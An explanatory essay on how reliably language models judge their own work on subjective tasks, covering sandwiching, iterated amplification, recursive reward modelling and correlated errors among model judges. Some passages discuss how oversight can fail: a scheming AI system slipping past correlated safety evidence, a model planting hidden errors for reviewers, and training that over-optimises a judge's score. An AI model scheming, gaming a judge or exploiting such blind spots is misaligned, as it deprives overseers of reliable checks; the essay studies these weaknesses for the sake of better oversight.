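# How reliably AI models judge their own work on subjective tasks, and how to oversee work that cannot be checked

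## Tasks without an answer key, and the case for letting a model judge its own work

Self-evaluation means having a language model score, compare or criticise text that it, or a copy of it, produced. Developers use it to pick the best of several drafts and to generate scores for further training. It appeals to them most for work that has no answer key, such as essays, advice, stories and plans. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of language model use is open-ended in this way. Self-evaluation is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI work that people cannot evaluate well enough, or often enough, without help.

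A user might ask a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers, or for a condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died. A program can test the function in a fraction of a second by running it on a thousand random lists and checking that the numbers come back in order with none missing. No comparable test exists for the letter. A program could check that the letter gets the father's name right and fits on a page, but it could still be cold or presume a faith the family does not hold.

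The difference matters because training needs a signal that indicates which outputs to make more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several outputs for the same request. Each output receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the better-scoring ones more likely. Motwani and colleagues subtract the group's average from each score, so four outputs with scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7 yield signals of −1, 0, 0 and +1.

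For the sorting function, the score can come from the tests, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has brought large gains in mathematics and code. It works for any checkable task, meaning one whose result somebody can test by comparing it with a known answer, using a proof checker or running a program. For the letter, developers can use human preferences. People read pairs of outputs and choose the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the predictions. Developers can also use a model judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs directly, sometimes with a rubric (a list of separate criteria). When the judge is the policy or a copy of it, this is self-evaluation. Reward models and model judges both supply a proxy reward, a score that stands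 in for the quality people want.

Having people grade every output is rarely practical. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) needed up to about 100,000 graded samples to train a small model directly on an expert's grades, with a stronger model standing in for the expert. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts took over an hour on average to make each comparison. At an hour each, 100,000 grades would take one person about fifty working years.

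### Three ways to lack an answer key

A task may have no answer key for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. Sometimes checking is expensive, though any competent person who did it would reach the same result. A cheaper grader that imitates the expensive one may solve this problem. Sometimes competent experts disagree even after a careful look. Pooling their opinions helps, provided they make independent errors. And sometimes quality depends on whom the work serves, so two people can reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken. Pooling can do harm here, since averaging what a devout family and a secular one want from a letter would produce a letter that suits neither.

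Mathematical proofs are hard to check almost entirely because of the time and effort required. A referee may need months to check a long proof, but once somebody has translated it into a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects it. Mathematicians can then disagree about little except whether the theorem was worth proving.

A reply to a patient is harder to judge. OpenAI's HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria for a good answer, includes verdicts from 186 physicians on whether replies met those criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in the physicians' strictness explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion being judged explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was due to the individual case or to noise. Missing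 context and ambiguous phrasing raised the odds of disagreement about two and a half times, while genuine medical uncertainty left them unchanged. Supplying the missing facts would therefore remove some of the disagreement, but Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that this would affect only about 3% of the variance. The audience also matters, because a frightened patient and a nurse may need different replies to the same question.

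The surest test of a research plan is to carry it out, which may take months. Experts also disagree about plans in advance. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) points to wide variation among researchers who rated the novelty of machine-generated research ideas, and treats that variation as a structural feature of judging creative work rather than noise in the ratings. Still, a reviewer's opinion of a plan can turn out to be wrong, because running the experiment eventually shows whether it was informative.

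A poem takes only a minute to read, but its quality is hard to check because readers disagree. The best evidence comes from prose fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared short excerpts by human writers and AI models, without knowing which was which. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers favoured the human excerpts for writing quality by odds of nearly eight to one, while the general readers favoured the AI excerpts by odds of 1.8 to one. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds a similar division in 101 readers' judgements of 1,471 stories. One group, mostly non-experts, put readability and textual richness first, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to theme and rhetorical variety.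 Readers with different standards can still agree about particular texts, though. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model further on each imitated author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI excerpts.

A fuzzy task is one without clear criteria for success, on which competent experts may disagree. It is also subjective if the quality of the work depends at least partly on the taste or values of the people it serves. The poem and the condolence letter are subjective, while the research plan is fuzzy but only slightly subjective.

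*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a more official definition of "fuzzy", based on a distinction Jan Leike drew in the newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem* (2024). Crisp tasks have clear evaluation criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if it is hard to explain how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when "human judgement about whether an output is correct is systematically flawed". The paper's central example is judging whether a new AI system is safe, which requires combining many correlated pieces of evidence.

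Bowkis and colleagues class writing as easy to supervise because, they argue, people can give a reliable training signal for it. This seems half right for the condolence letter. People's judgments can be systematically wrong only if there is a correct verdict to miss, and it is hard to say what that verdict could be other than the recipient's response. But the paid graders are not the bereaved. The split between trained and general readers suggests that people judging on a recipient's behalf can repeatedly misjudge what the recipient would like, and in the same direction each time.

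### Reliability and validity

A judge's reliability is easy to confuse with its validity. A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when asked again and agrees with other judges. It is valid if its verdicts measure what people want them to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon explain the difference in *The black box of AI assessment* (April 2026), drawing on their work at No More Marking, a company that assesses pupils' writing by having judges choose the better of two essays. They point out that an AI judge that measured only length would be highly reproducible, but its verdicts could still be meaningless as a measure of the writing.

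Their own AI judges agree with one another more than human judges do, which is evidence of reliability. As evidence of validity, they report that the AI agrees with a human judge on 82–83% of pairs, compared with about 85% for two humans, and that its scores rise with pupils' age along the curve earlier research predicts. Also, when Christodoulou read through the largest disagreements between human and machine, most came from people pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting. These results are encouraging, but the company sells the system and the article gives no sample sizes.

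Models can mark university essays consistently and still disagree with human markers. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a study of psychology examinations at three British universities, had three leading models re-mark 100 essays over five days. The marks barely changed, with an intraclass correlation between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means that repeated marks are identical. Yet the combined models agreed with the human markers on the degree class for only 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. Compared with the human markers, every model marked strong essays several points lower and weak essays higher. The models also gave more credit for length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences, which had almost no relation to the human marks. Part of the contrast with the school results arises because choosing between two essays, where random guessing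 is right half the time, is easier than placing one essay in one of five classes.

A more direct test of validity is to edit a text and see whether the verdict changes when it should. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven model judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits, such as reordering clauses or changing the register, did not affect the correct verdict. Others changed it with a few words, for instance by extending a result about one river basin to all basins. Human annotators determined which edits should change the verdict. With the judges set to be comparably stable, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. A judge that gave every claim the same verdict would score 100% and 0%. Asking the judges the same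 question twice would not have exposed this weakness. The test covered only claims about evidence, so the figures may not carry over to letters or stories.

### How often people agree

Researchers nearly always measure a model judge's validity on subjective work by comparing it with people, but human judgments are themselves inconsistent. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has some of the largest data on this. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, used marking from summer 2017 to estimate how likely a candidate was to receive the "definitive" grade, which is based on senior examiners' marks. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature, though nearly every candidate came within one grade of the definitive one. The paper notes that some answers may deserve more than one mark, while exam boards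 record only one, so not every departure from the definitive grade is an error.

Other figures for open-ended work fall in a similar range.

| Work judged | People with people | Model with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of school essays | about 85% | 82–83% | Christodoulou and Wheadon |
| Professional work products | 71% | 66% | *GDPval* |
| Whether a health reply meets a criterion | 55–75% | 55–75% | Borgohain and Mariathas |
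| Quality of literary excerpts, trained readers | κ = 0.41 | – | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
| Quality of literary excerpts, general readers | κ = 0.08 | – | Chakrabarty and colleagues |

κ (kappa) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. If each option won half the time, a κ of 0.41 would correspond to raw agreement of about 70%, and 0.08 to about 54%. The literary figures are for text produced by prompting alone, before the further training on an author's works.

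Rates like these limit what anyone can learn about a model judge. Suppose one output in every pair really is better, and each expert picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The 71% agreement in *GDPval* implies a *q* of about 0.82. A flawless judge would therefore agree with any one expert only 82% of the time, and an automated grader that agrees 66% of the time would choose the better output in about 75% of pairs.

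On this simple model, a judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against physicians' verdicts on HealthBench, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. The model could be less erratic than a single physician, or it could equally have picked up mistakes the physicians share, and the score cannot separate the two. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds a further distortion in studies of how models judge code summaries and the notes programmers attach to their changes. Where the human raters disagree, merging their verdicts into a single label often makes model judges appear to match or surpass people.

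The calculation doesn't hold for subjective tasks, because it assumes that one output in each pair is better. We can still measure how well a judge agrees with people, but the result means very little unless we specify which people. In Narayanan (2026), *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, a model rated 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated. The model's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the experts' and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were not guessing, since any one of them predicted the rest of the panel at about 0.62. The model's weakness doesn't explain the gap either, because the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings just as badly, and a judge 64 times larger than the smallest one tested got no closer. The two panels followed somewhat different procedures, and the data don't show which panel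 was right.

The shortfall also seems to grow as the criteria become more subjective. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement on task quality, but 58% and 66% on two subjective criteria.

### Testing oversight where someone can check it

It is impossible to tell whether a method for overseeing work has succeeded if nobody can check the work. Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), proposed a way round this that she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group supervises the model with whatever help the method provides, while the more capable group takes no part in the training and checks the result. Bowman and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*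 (2022), developed the idea into a research programme. On two hard question-answering tasks, they found that non-experts produced surprisingly good, though imperfect, answers simply by talking the questions through with a model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software, with users who know roughly what they want but cannot fully specify it or verify that they got it.

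Sandwiching needs a group whose judgment can be treated as correct. Physicians can fill that role reasonably well for medical advice. For a condolence letter, bereaved people would be better placed to judge, and professional writers might be the wrong choice. Once a model surpasses every expert, no such group exists. Cotra thought techniques that had worked in sandwiching experiments had a good chance of continuing to work at that point, but she was very unsure what testing would look like.

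Researchers often summarise the outcome as the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a baseline and the best attainable performance that a method closes:

performance gap recovered = (score with the method − baseline score) ÷ (best attainable score − baseline score)

Suppose a model's letters score 40 before training and 80 after training on the experts' grades. If training on a cheaper judge's grades raises the score to 70 instead, it recovers 30 points of the 40-point gain, or 75%.

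Ye and Benton used this measure for self-evaluation, again with a stronger model standing in for the expert. Training on the expert's grades raised the scores of short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 39 points. Training on Qwen3-8B's own grades recovered 8% of that gain, about 3 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote plans for AI safety experiments, training on the expert's grades added 18 points, and training on its own grades recovered 39% of that, about 7 points. Both results somewhat overstate how well self-evaluation works, because the expert was available to detect when further training had begun to do harm. The percentages are also misleading if the expert's grades reward the wrong thing, because a method could then recover 100% of the gap by teaching the model that same wrong thing.

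### The argument for self-evaluation

Why expect a model's own verdicts to teach it anything? Motwani and colleagues start from the familiar observation that it is easier to recognise a compelling story than to write one. Writing means searching an enormous space of possible texts, whereas judging means ranking the few on the table. If this holds within a single model, the drafts it selects as its best will exceed its average draft in quality, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. Training can then raise the average towards the selected drafts, with no human graders and no stronger model. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

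1. The model can tell its better outputs from its worse.
2. It does not favour outputs for being its own.
3. Its standard is one that the people served would endorse.
4. All this stays true once the model trains on its own verdicts.

Each of these can fail even when the others do not. A model that does not recognize a phrase as a cliché will not avoid it when writing or penalize it when judging, so its ranking of its own letters carries little information about that fault.

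Self-preference means favouring an output because it is one's own, beyond what its quality warrants, and it differs from poor ranking. If a model gave all its own work the same bonus, this would not change how it ranked eight of its own drafts, but it would bias a comparison with a letter by somebody else. If the bonus were larger for drafts more typical of the model's habits, it could also change the ranking among the model's own drafts, and so steer training.

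The premise about standards concerns validity, which for subjective tasks depends on the audience. A judge that ranks letters by the taste of trained writers could be perfectly consistent and show no self-preference, yet still serve a grieving family badly. Measuring the judge alone would not reveal this, so somebody has to ask the family, or people like them.

Training a model on a judge's scores moves it towards whatever scores highly, including outputs that the judge overrates. Past some point, the score can keep rising while quality does not (over-optimisation). A judge that is right about the current drafts may be wrong about those the model writes after training, so a developer who trains on the scores needs the judge to be reliable on both. This matters less to someone who only wants the best of eight letters, because picking one doesn't change the model.

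## Iterated amplification when the task cannot be checked

A developer who doubts a model's verdicts can try to improve the judge before training on its scores, for example by giving it help. A person who could not assess a hundred-page plan alone might manage with a dozen assistants who each read one part, and the assistants could be copies of the model in training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method called iterated amplification. The method was meant for tasks such as designing a transit system, which no single person can do or judge well and whose results take years to appear.

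### A person and many copies of a model

The method needs a person, H, and a model, X. One cycle runs as follows:

1. H receives a question from a large pool.
2. H asks a smaller question that would help, and a copy of X answers it. H reads the answer and asks another, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. H combines what the copies have said into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give that final answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
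5. The cycle starts again with the improved X as H's assistant.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to answer those. H can then hand the easy questions to X and attempt slightly harder ones, which X learns next. H working with several copies of X can always answer slightly harder questions than X alone, so X keeps learning from the team. If all goes well, X alone eventually gives roughly the answers that an enormous hierarchy of people would have given. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate H's part, and use it to generate most of the training data.

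In iterated amplification, the standard for a good answer exists only in how H chooses questions and combines the replies. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, improved through a similar cycle, but the rules of the game determined who had won. Because iterated amplification needs no outside score, it is a candidate for tasks without an answer key, but nothing in the procedure will correct H's standard if it is bad.

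OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) bases the method on the assumption that people can identify the smaller components of a piece of the task and can do very small instances themselves. For example, a person defending a computer network might ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A very small instance might be judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

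Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles with exact answers, including finding the shortest path between two points in a network and working out the value of a variable defined by a chain of other variables. A short program stood in for H. Another puzzle has a fixed rule that sends each of 64 items to some item in the set, and the question might be where item *x* ends up after 32 applications. The program queries X for where *x* lands after 16 applications, then for where that item lands after 16 more, so it needs no method for taking 32 steps at once.

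X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So the cycle can be stable, and teaching a model how to split a problem can take much less supervision than teaching it the solutions.

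Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way they would do it. The puzzles also limited errors in two ways that matter for essays and advice. First, the program looked up the answers to the smallest questions, so these were always right. The smallest questions about a condolence letter, such as whether a sentence sounds too formal, have no answers to look up. Second, when X's replies contradicted one another, the program could often detect it and return a question mark instead of an answer. Without such safeguards, errors multiply. If each step had a 2% chance of being wrong, a chain of 32 steps would come out right only about half the time. Even in the puzzles, accuracy fell slightly from one level to the next, because each answer depended on several correct answers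 from the level below.

### Amplifying the judge

For an essay or a plan, it may be more useful to amplify a person's ability to evaluate the work than their ability to write it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to do this called recursive reward modelling. People first use a reward model to train an assistant on a task they can evaluate unaided. The assistant then helps them rate a second model's outputs on a harder task, and the second model can help them evaluate a third.

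Leike and colleagues give the example of training a model to write a fantasy novel. Reading and rating each draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so they can train assistants to do them. The user then rates the novel with the help of the assistants' reports.

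The proposal depends on work being easier to evaluate than to produce, which is also the motivation for self-evaluation. It also requires the list of jobs to be exhaustive, since training may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. If no assistant checks for originality, the model could learn to write well-paced copies of existing books. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose the list and another look for omissions, though people would then depend on the second model to find them. They leave open whether small mistakes by one assistant would lead to larger ones in the next model. They also consider only one model serving one user and set aside the question of whose preferences to use, which is much of the difficulty with a novel or a condolence letter.

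Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran the main early test on a task without an answer key. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time, and the books averaged over 100,000, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of ten to thirteen, and repeated this until one summary remained. At every level, people wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the model trained on both. Someone judging an upper-level summary read only the summaries it was made from. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person over thirteen hours, more than fifty times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

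This was a simplified version of amplification. Nobody had to think of good subquestions, because a program chose where to split the text. It also left out the final imitation step. Wu and colleagues did not train the model to summarise a book in one step, so the finished model still worked its way up from the passages each time. The experiment therefore tested how well people could judge the parts and how well the model combined them.

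Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, too late for GPT-3 to have seen them. The readers wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries was better. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the readers' own. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, as did some human summaries.

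The whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step. Some errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, which the surrounding chapter shows is for a dance. The model had only the passage and a few earlier summaries, and it reported a marriage proposal. Other errors came from losing the main point, as in a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also note that a major theme can disappear even when every step is done well, because a novel may build up love or resentment through many small details that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

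More training at the upper levels did not solve the problem. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on every level, and the last large model trained on every level was worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues could not explain this, but they found that people agreed less when the summaries they were working from were less coherent, so human feedback became noisier where the model's help was poor. People were also instructed to judge each summary against the text one level below it. If they had been free to consult the book, they could have caught the mistaken proposal.

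Some of these limits no longer apply. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used a small open model that can read 256,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, enough for a typical novel. But a person overseeing the model may still have time to read only the summaries, and some work is too large for any model to read at once. Difficulty also depends on the kind of text. Six of the 40 books were non-fiction, and their summaries ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th, perhaps because a history or a memoir divides into chapters more cleanly than a plot does.

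### Grading a policy memo

Amplification can produce a good grade for a piece of writing only if the grading can be split into parts that someone can judge separately. The combined verdict must then be as good as the separate verdicts, and the model must preserve that quality when it learns to imitate the combined verdict.

Suppose a city council asks how to help low-paid residents get to work, and a twenty-paragraph memo recommends making the buses free. An official grades the memo by having copies of a model read one paragraph each. One paragraph forecasts 30% more passengers, based on cities that abolished fares and kept their timetables. Another balances the budget by halving the early-morning service. All twenty paragraphs pass because each is clear, accurate and well sourced. But the forecast depends on keeping the timetable that the budget cuts, and hospital porters who start work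 at six would lose their bus, so the memo fails to do what the council asked.

The task can be split. Christiano and colleagues split a similar task, comparing two designs for a transit system, into usefulness, cost and possible risks, each with its own smaller questions. The official could add a question about whether any two paragraphs conflict, much as OpenAI's network example includes a question about how two kinds of attack might interact. Twenty paragraphs make 190 pairs, which a model could check with little compute, and it might well catch this contradiction. But some conflicts only appear when three or more paragraphs are read together, and comparing paragraphs does not reveal what is missing from all of them. If a night shuttle would help the porters more at a tenth of the cost, no report on the existing text will include it, so someone has to think to ask what the memo left out.

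Christiano and colleagues require only that the team do somewhat better than one copy working alone, not that the task be split perfectly. They think this is likely because human organisations so often outperform individuals. An official with twenty reports probably would grade the memo better than a model that skimmed it once. This is a good reason to expect some improvement from the first few cycles, but the improvement could stop well short of a sound grade if H never asks the question on which the memo fails.

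The paragraphs are also hard to judge separately. Nobody can say whether a 30% rise is plausible without knowing how often the buses will run, just as nobody could interpret the request in *Pride and Prejudice* from the passage alone. The official could give each copy a summary of the rest of the memo, but the summary might omit the timetable. Matters of taste are even harder to judge in isolation, because whether a blunt sentence is appropriate depends on the reader and the tone of the surrounding text. Bowkis and colleagues point out that splitting a fuzzy task usually leaves some parts fuzzy, while the existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part. They think splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true of the research they have in mind is, in their view, an open question.

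How the official combines the reports matters as much as their quality. Averaging twenty marks of about 85 gives about 85. This works reasonably well for faults that add up, such as clumsy sentences, but one contradiction can ruin a memo however good the rest is. Combining the reports also requires value judgments, such as how much extra tax an early bus is worth. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and hope that X will learn the person's values along with the facts. Here X would learn the official's values, which the porters may not share. If the councillors disagree with each other, there is no single way of combining the reports for X to learn.

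Finally, X has to learn to give the team's grade without going through the team's steps. Christiano and colleagues note that it may do this in a completely different way, which they count as an advantage because considering a problem as a whole can be more efficient. Researchers can check whether a shortcut gives the right answer to a puzzle, but for memos they can only check whether X agrees with the team. Suppose one memo in twenty contains a fatal contradiction. A copy that learned everything except how to look for contradictions would still agree with the team on about 95% of memos, and it would be the official's assistant in the next cycle. Researchers could find the gap by planting contradictions in test memos, but only if they already suspected it.

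Recent work on models that delegate to copies of themselves mostly avoids this problem by keeping the overall task checkable. Gandhi and colleagues reward each copy for succeeding at its own job and, in some experiments, for how many of the jobs it delegated were done successfully. The models learned to delegate up to ten levels deep on tasks where a program can score the final answer, such as crafting an item from raw materials or answering questions about long documents. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model write criteria for each job before delegating it, then mark the result against them. The criteria helped little, and inconsistently, until the researchers trained the model to write criteria that ranked successful attempts above failed ones, as judged by a program or a separate model. They did not reward the criteria based on the final result,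 because the model might then learn to write criteria and solutions that together inflated the scores. No program can determine which attempts at a policy memo succeeded, so a developer would have to get that information from people or from another fallible judge.

### When twenty judgments share an error

Suppose the official has found a good set of questions and has twenty scores that each estimate the quality of the whole memo. Averaging the scores will cancel out fewer mistakes if the judges tend to make the same ones.

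Let each score have an error with variance *s*², and let the errors of any two scores have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of *n* scores is made up of *n* individual variances, *s*² each, and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, *rs*² each. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of their mean:

variance of the mean = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With twenty independent scores, this is a twentieth of *s*². With a correlation of 0.3 it is 0.335*s*², about a third, so the twenty scores carry only as much information as three independent ones. Adding more scores hardly helps, because only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. The first stays at *r*, so even a million scores would leave 30% of the original variance.

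Suppose the pass mark is 60, the memo deserves 55, and each score is typically off by 10 points in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average of twenty scores will wrongly pass the memo about 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it will do so about 19% of the time. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the judges share on every memo. If they all give five extra points for confident prose, averaging does not remove those points.

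A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for model judges, though the true figure may be higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. In *RoPoLL* (2026), thirteen judges rated how helpful replies were, and their scores had an average correlation of about 0.49. At that level, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about two independent judges. The 0.49 figure may overstate the problem, since scores also correlate when judges notice the same real differences in quality.

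Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive the probability that two judges both accept the same false claim. If the judges accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two judges that each accept 20% of false claims would jointly accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, and 8.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate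 second judge may therefore help more than one that differs more from the first.

More accurate judges may also be less independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincided more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Marking against a rubric doesn't seem to solve the problem, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. These studies mostly rely on items with reference labels. On a subjective task, the judges may share a taste rather than an error. For example, if a model likes a stock phrase, all twenty copies of it will endorse that phrase to the family.

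Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of scalable oversight, including iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence. Their central case is deciding whether a new AI system is safe. They imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that the system is not scheming, that is, not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each paper has a 20% chance of missing a scheming system. If the papers fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, which would make them all miss, the chance is at least one in twenty. Each paper's stated uncertainty may be correct, and the mistake arises only when someone combines the papers as if they were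 independent.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such dependence to come from AI researchers with the same weights and training, from human reviewers with the same biases, and from shared methods and assumptions. Some of it is easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. But papers can depend on each other as a group even when no two of them are correlated, and measuring *r* for every pair would not detect this. The pattern can also change suddenly. If several papers assume that AI systems lack an ability and a new system acquires it, those papers all fail together.

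Most existing methods assume that combining the parts is straightforward. In debate, where two models argue for opposite answers, a claim breaks down into the steps of a deductive argument, and one bad step is enough to refute it. But a safety assessment breaks down into probabilities, and nobody knows how they depend on one another. The person combining them can't solve this by always being more cautious, because ignoring dependence can make an estimate too high or too low. If a memo needs all twenty paragraphs to be sound, and each has a 95% chance of being so, the memo has a 36% chance of being sound if the paragraphs are independent and a 95% chance if they are either all sound or all unsound. Assuming independence makes the official too pessimistic about the memo, whereas it makes the reader of the ten papers far too confident.

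Bowkis and colleagues identify a gap in the methods but report no experiment in which that gap caused one of them to fail. Human committees and forecasters face the same problem. The researchers suggest borrowing from engineers, who sometimes diagram the probabilistic dependence between pieces of safety evidence. They also consider basing the assessment on a few key papers, though people would then have to trust whoever chose the papers. The problem is worst where nobody can learn from mistakes. If the city adopts the memo's plan and the plan is wrong, the council will see empty buses and can restore the timetable, but people who deploy a dangerous AI system may not get a second attempt.

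### Little progress on hard fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, who proposed recursive reward modelling with colleagues in 2018, later worked on the problem at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it focused its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. The team does not really know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a model reason do not help with them.

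If the guess is right, amplification is less likely to work, because it depends on a judge doing better with help than without. But the cause might be the labels rather than the tasks. People tend to label what they can judge quickly, and long reasoning may add little to those judgments. Disagreement between experts would also hide some of the benefit of reasoning, because it limits how well even a flawless judge can score. Reasoning might help most on tasks so hard to label that nobody has labelled them. Leike gives no figures for these experiments, so they are weak evidence against any particular method.

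Leike doubts that this failure will prevent AI from automating alignment research, even though such research is a hard fuzzy task. He points out that researchers can measure progress in many areas, for instance with the performance gap recovered, and can write and refine rubrics in others. He adds that models without good research taste could try many ideas, keep the most interesting findings and replicate them several times, and that decisions that depend on taste currently take up a very small fraction of his team's time. However, researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered only on tasks that somebody can already check, which weakens his argument about measuring progress.

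A commenter on the essay objected that average performance was the wrong concern. The commenter argued that science can be trusted because independent groups make different mistakes and correct each other, and that research by one model or a few closely related ones would lose that protection. People also couldn't inspect the fuzzy judgments separately, since even writing code for an experiment involves dozens of them, such as what to plot and which patterns to flag. The commenter also predicted that these judgments would get worse as models move beyond what people have done, because there will be fewer human examples to learn from and preference ratings, which are less reliable, will have more influence.

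Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern. He expected a period in which models would do more and more of the research while people still evaluated the important results, and he thought those people could spot shared errors and write prompts to avoid them. He thought most of the small judgment calls did not matter much. He added that models would not need to go far beyond human ability to automate research at a human level, because developers could collect examples from alignment researchers. But he accepted that improving performance on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's weakest points.

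Leike's answer on correlated errors depends on people noticing them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people may not, because training a model to win human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They propose an experiment that could measure how serious this problem is. One team would have a model hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, with AI help, would try to find them. If expert reviewers caught nearly all the correlated errors, Leike's plan would look much safer than if they caught only the obvious ones.

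Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to online discussions of AI alignment, has asked why language models seem not to reason well enough for iterated amplification to raise their abilities to arbitrary levels, even after training on nearly everything people have written. Dai's impression is that AI companies have therefore turned mainly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The problem might be how the models are built or trained. It might be human reasoning itself, in which case a vast hierarchy of people would get stuck too. Or perhaps no reasoner of any kind can reach arbitrary levels of ability just by consulting copies of itself.

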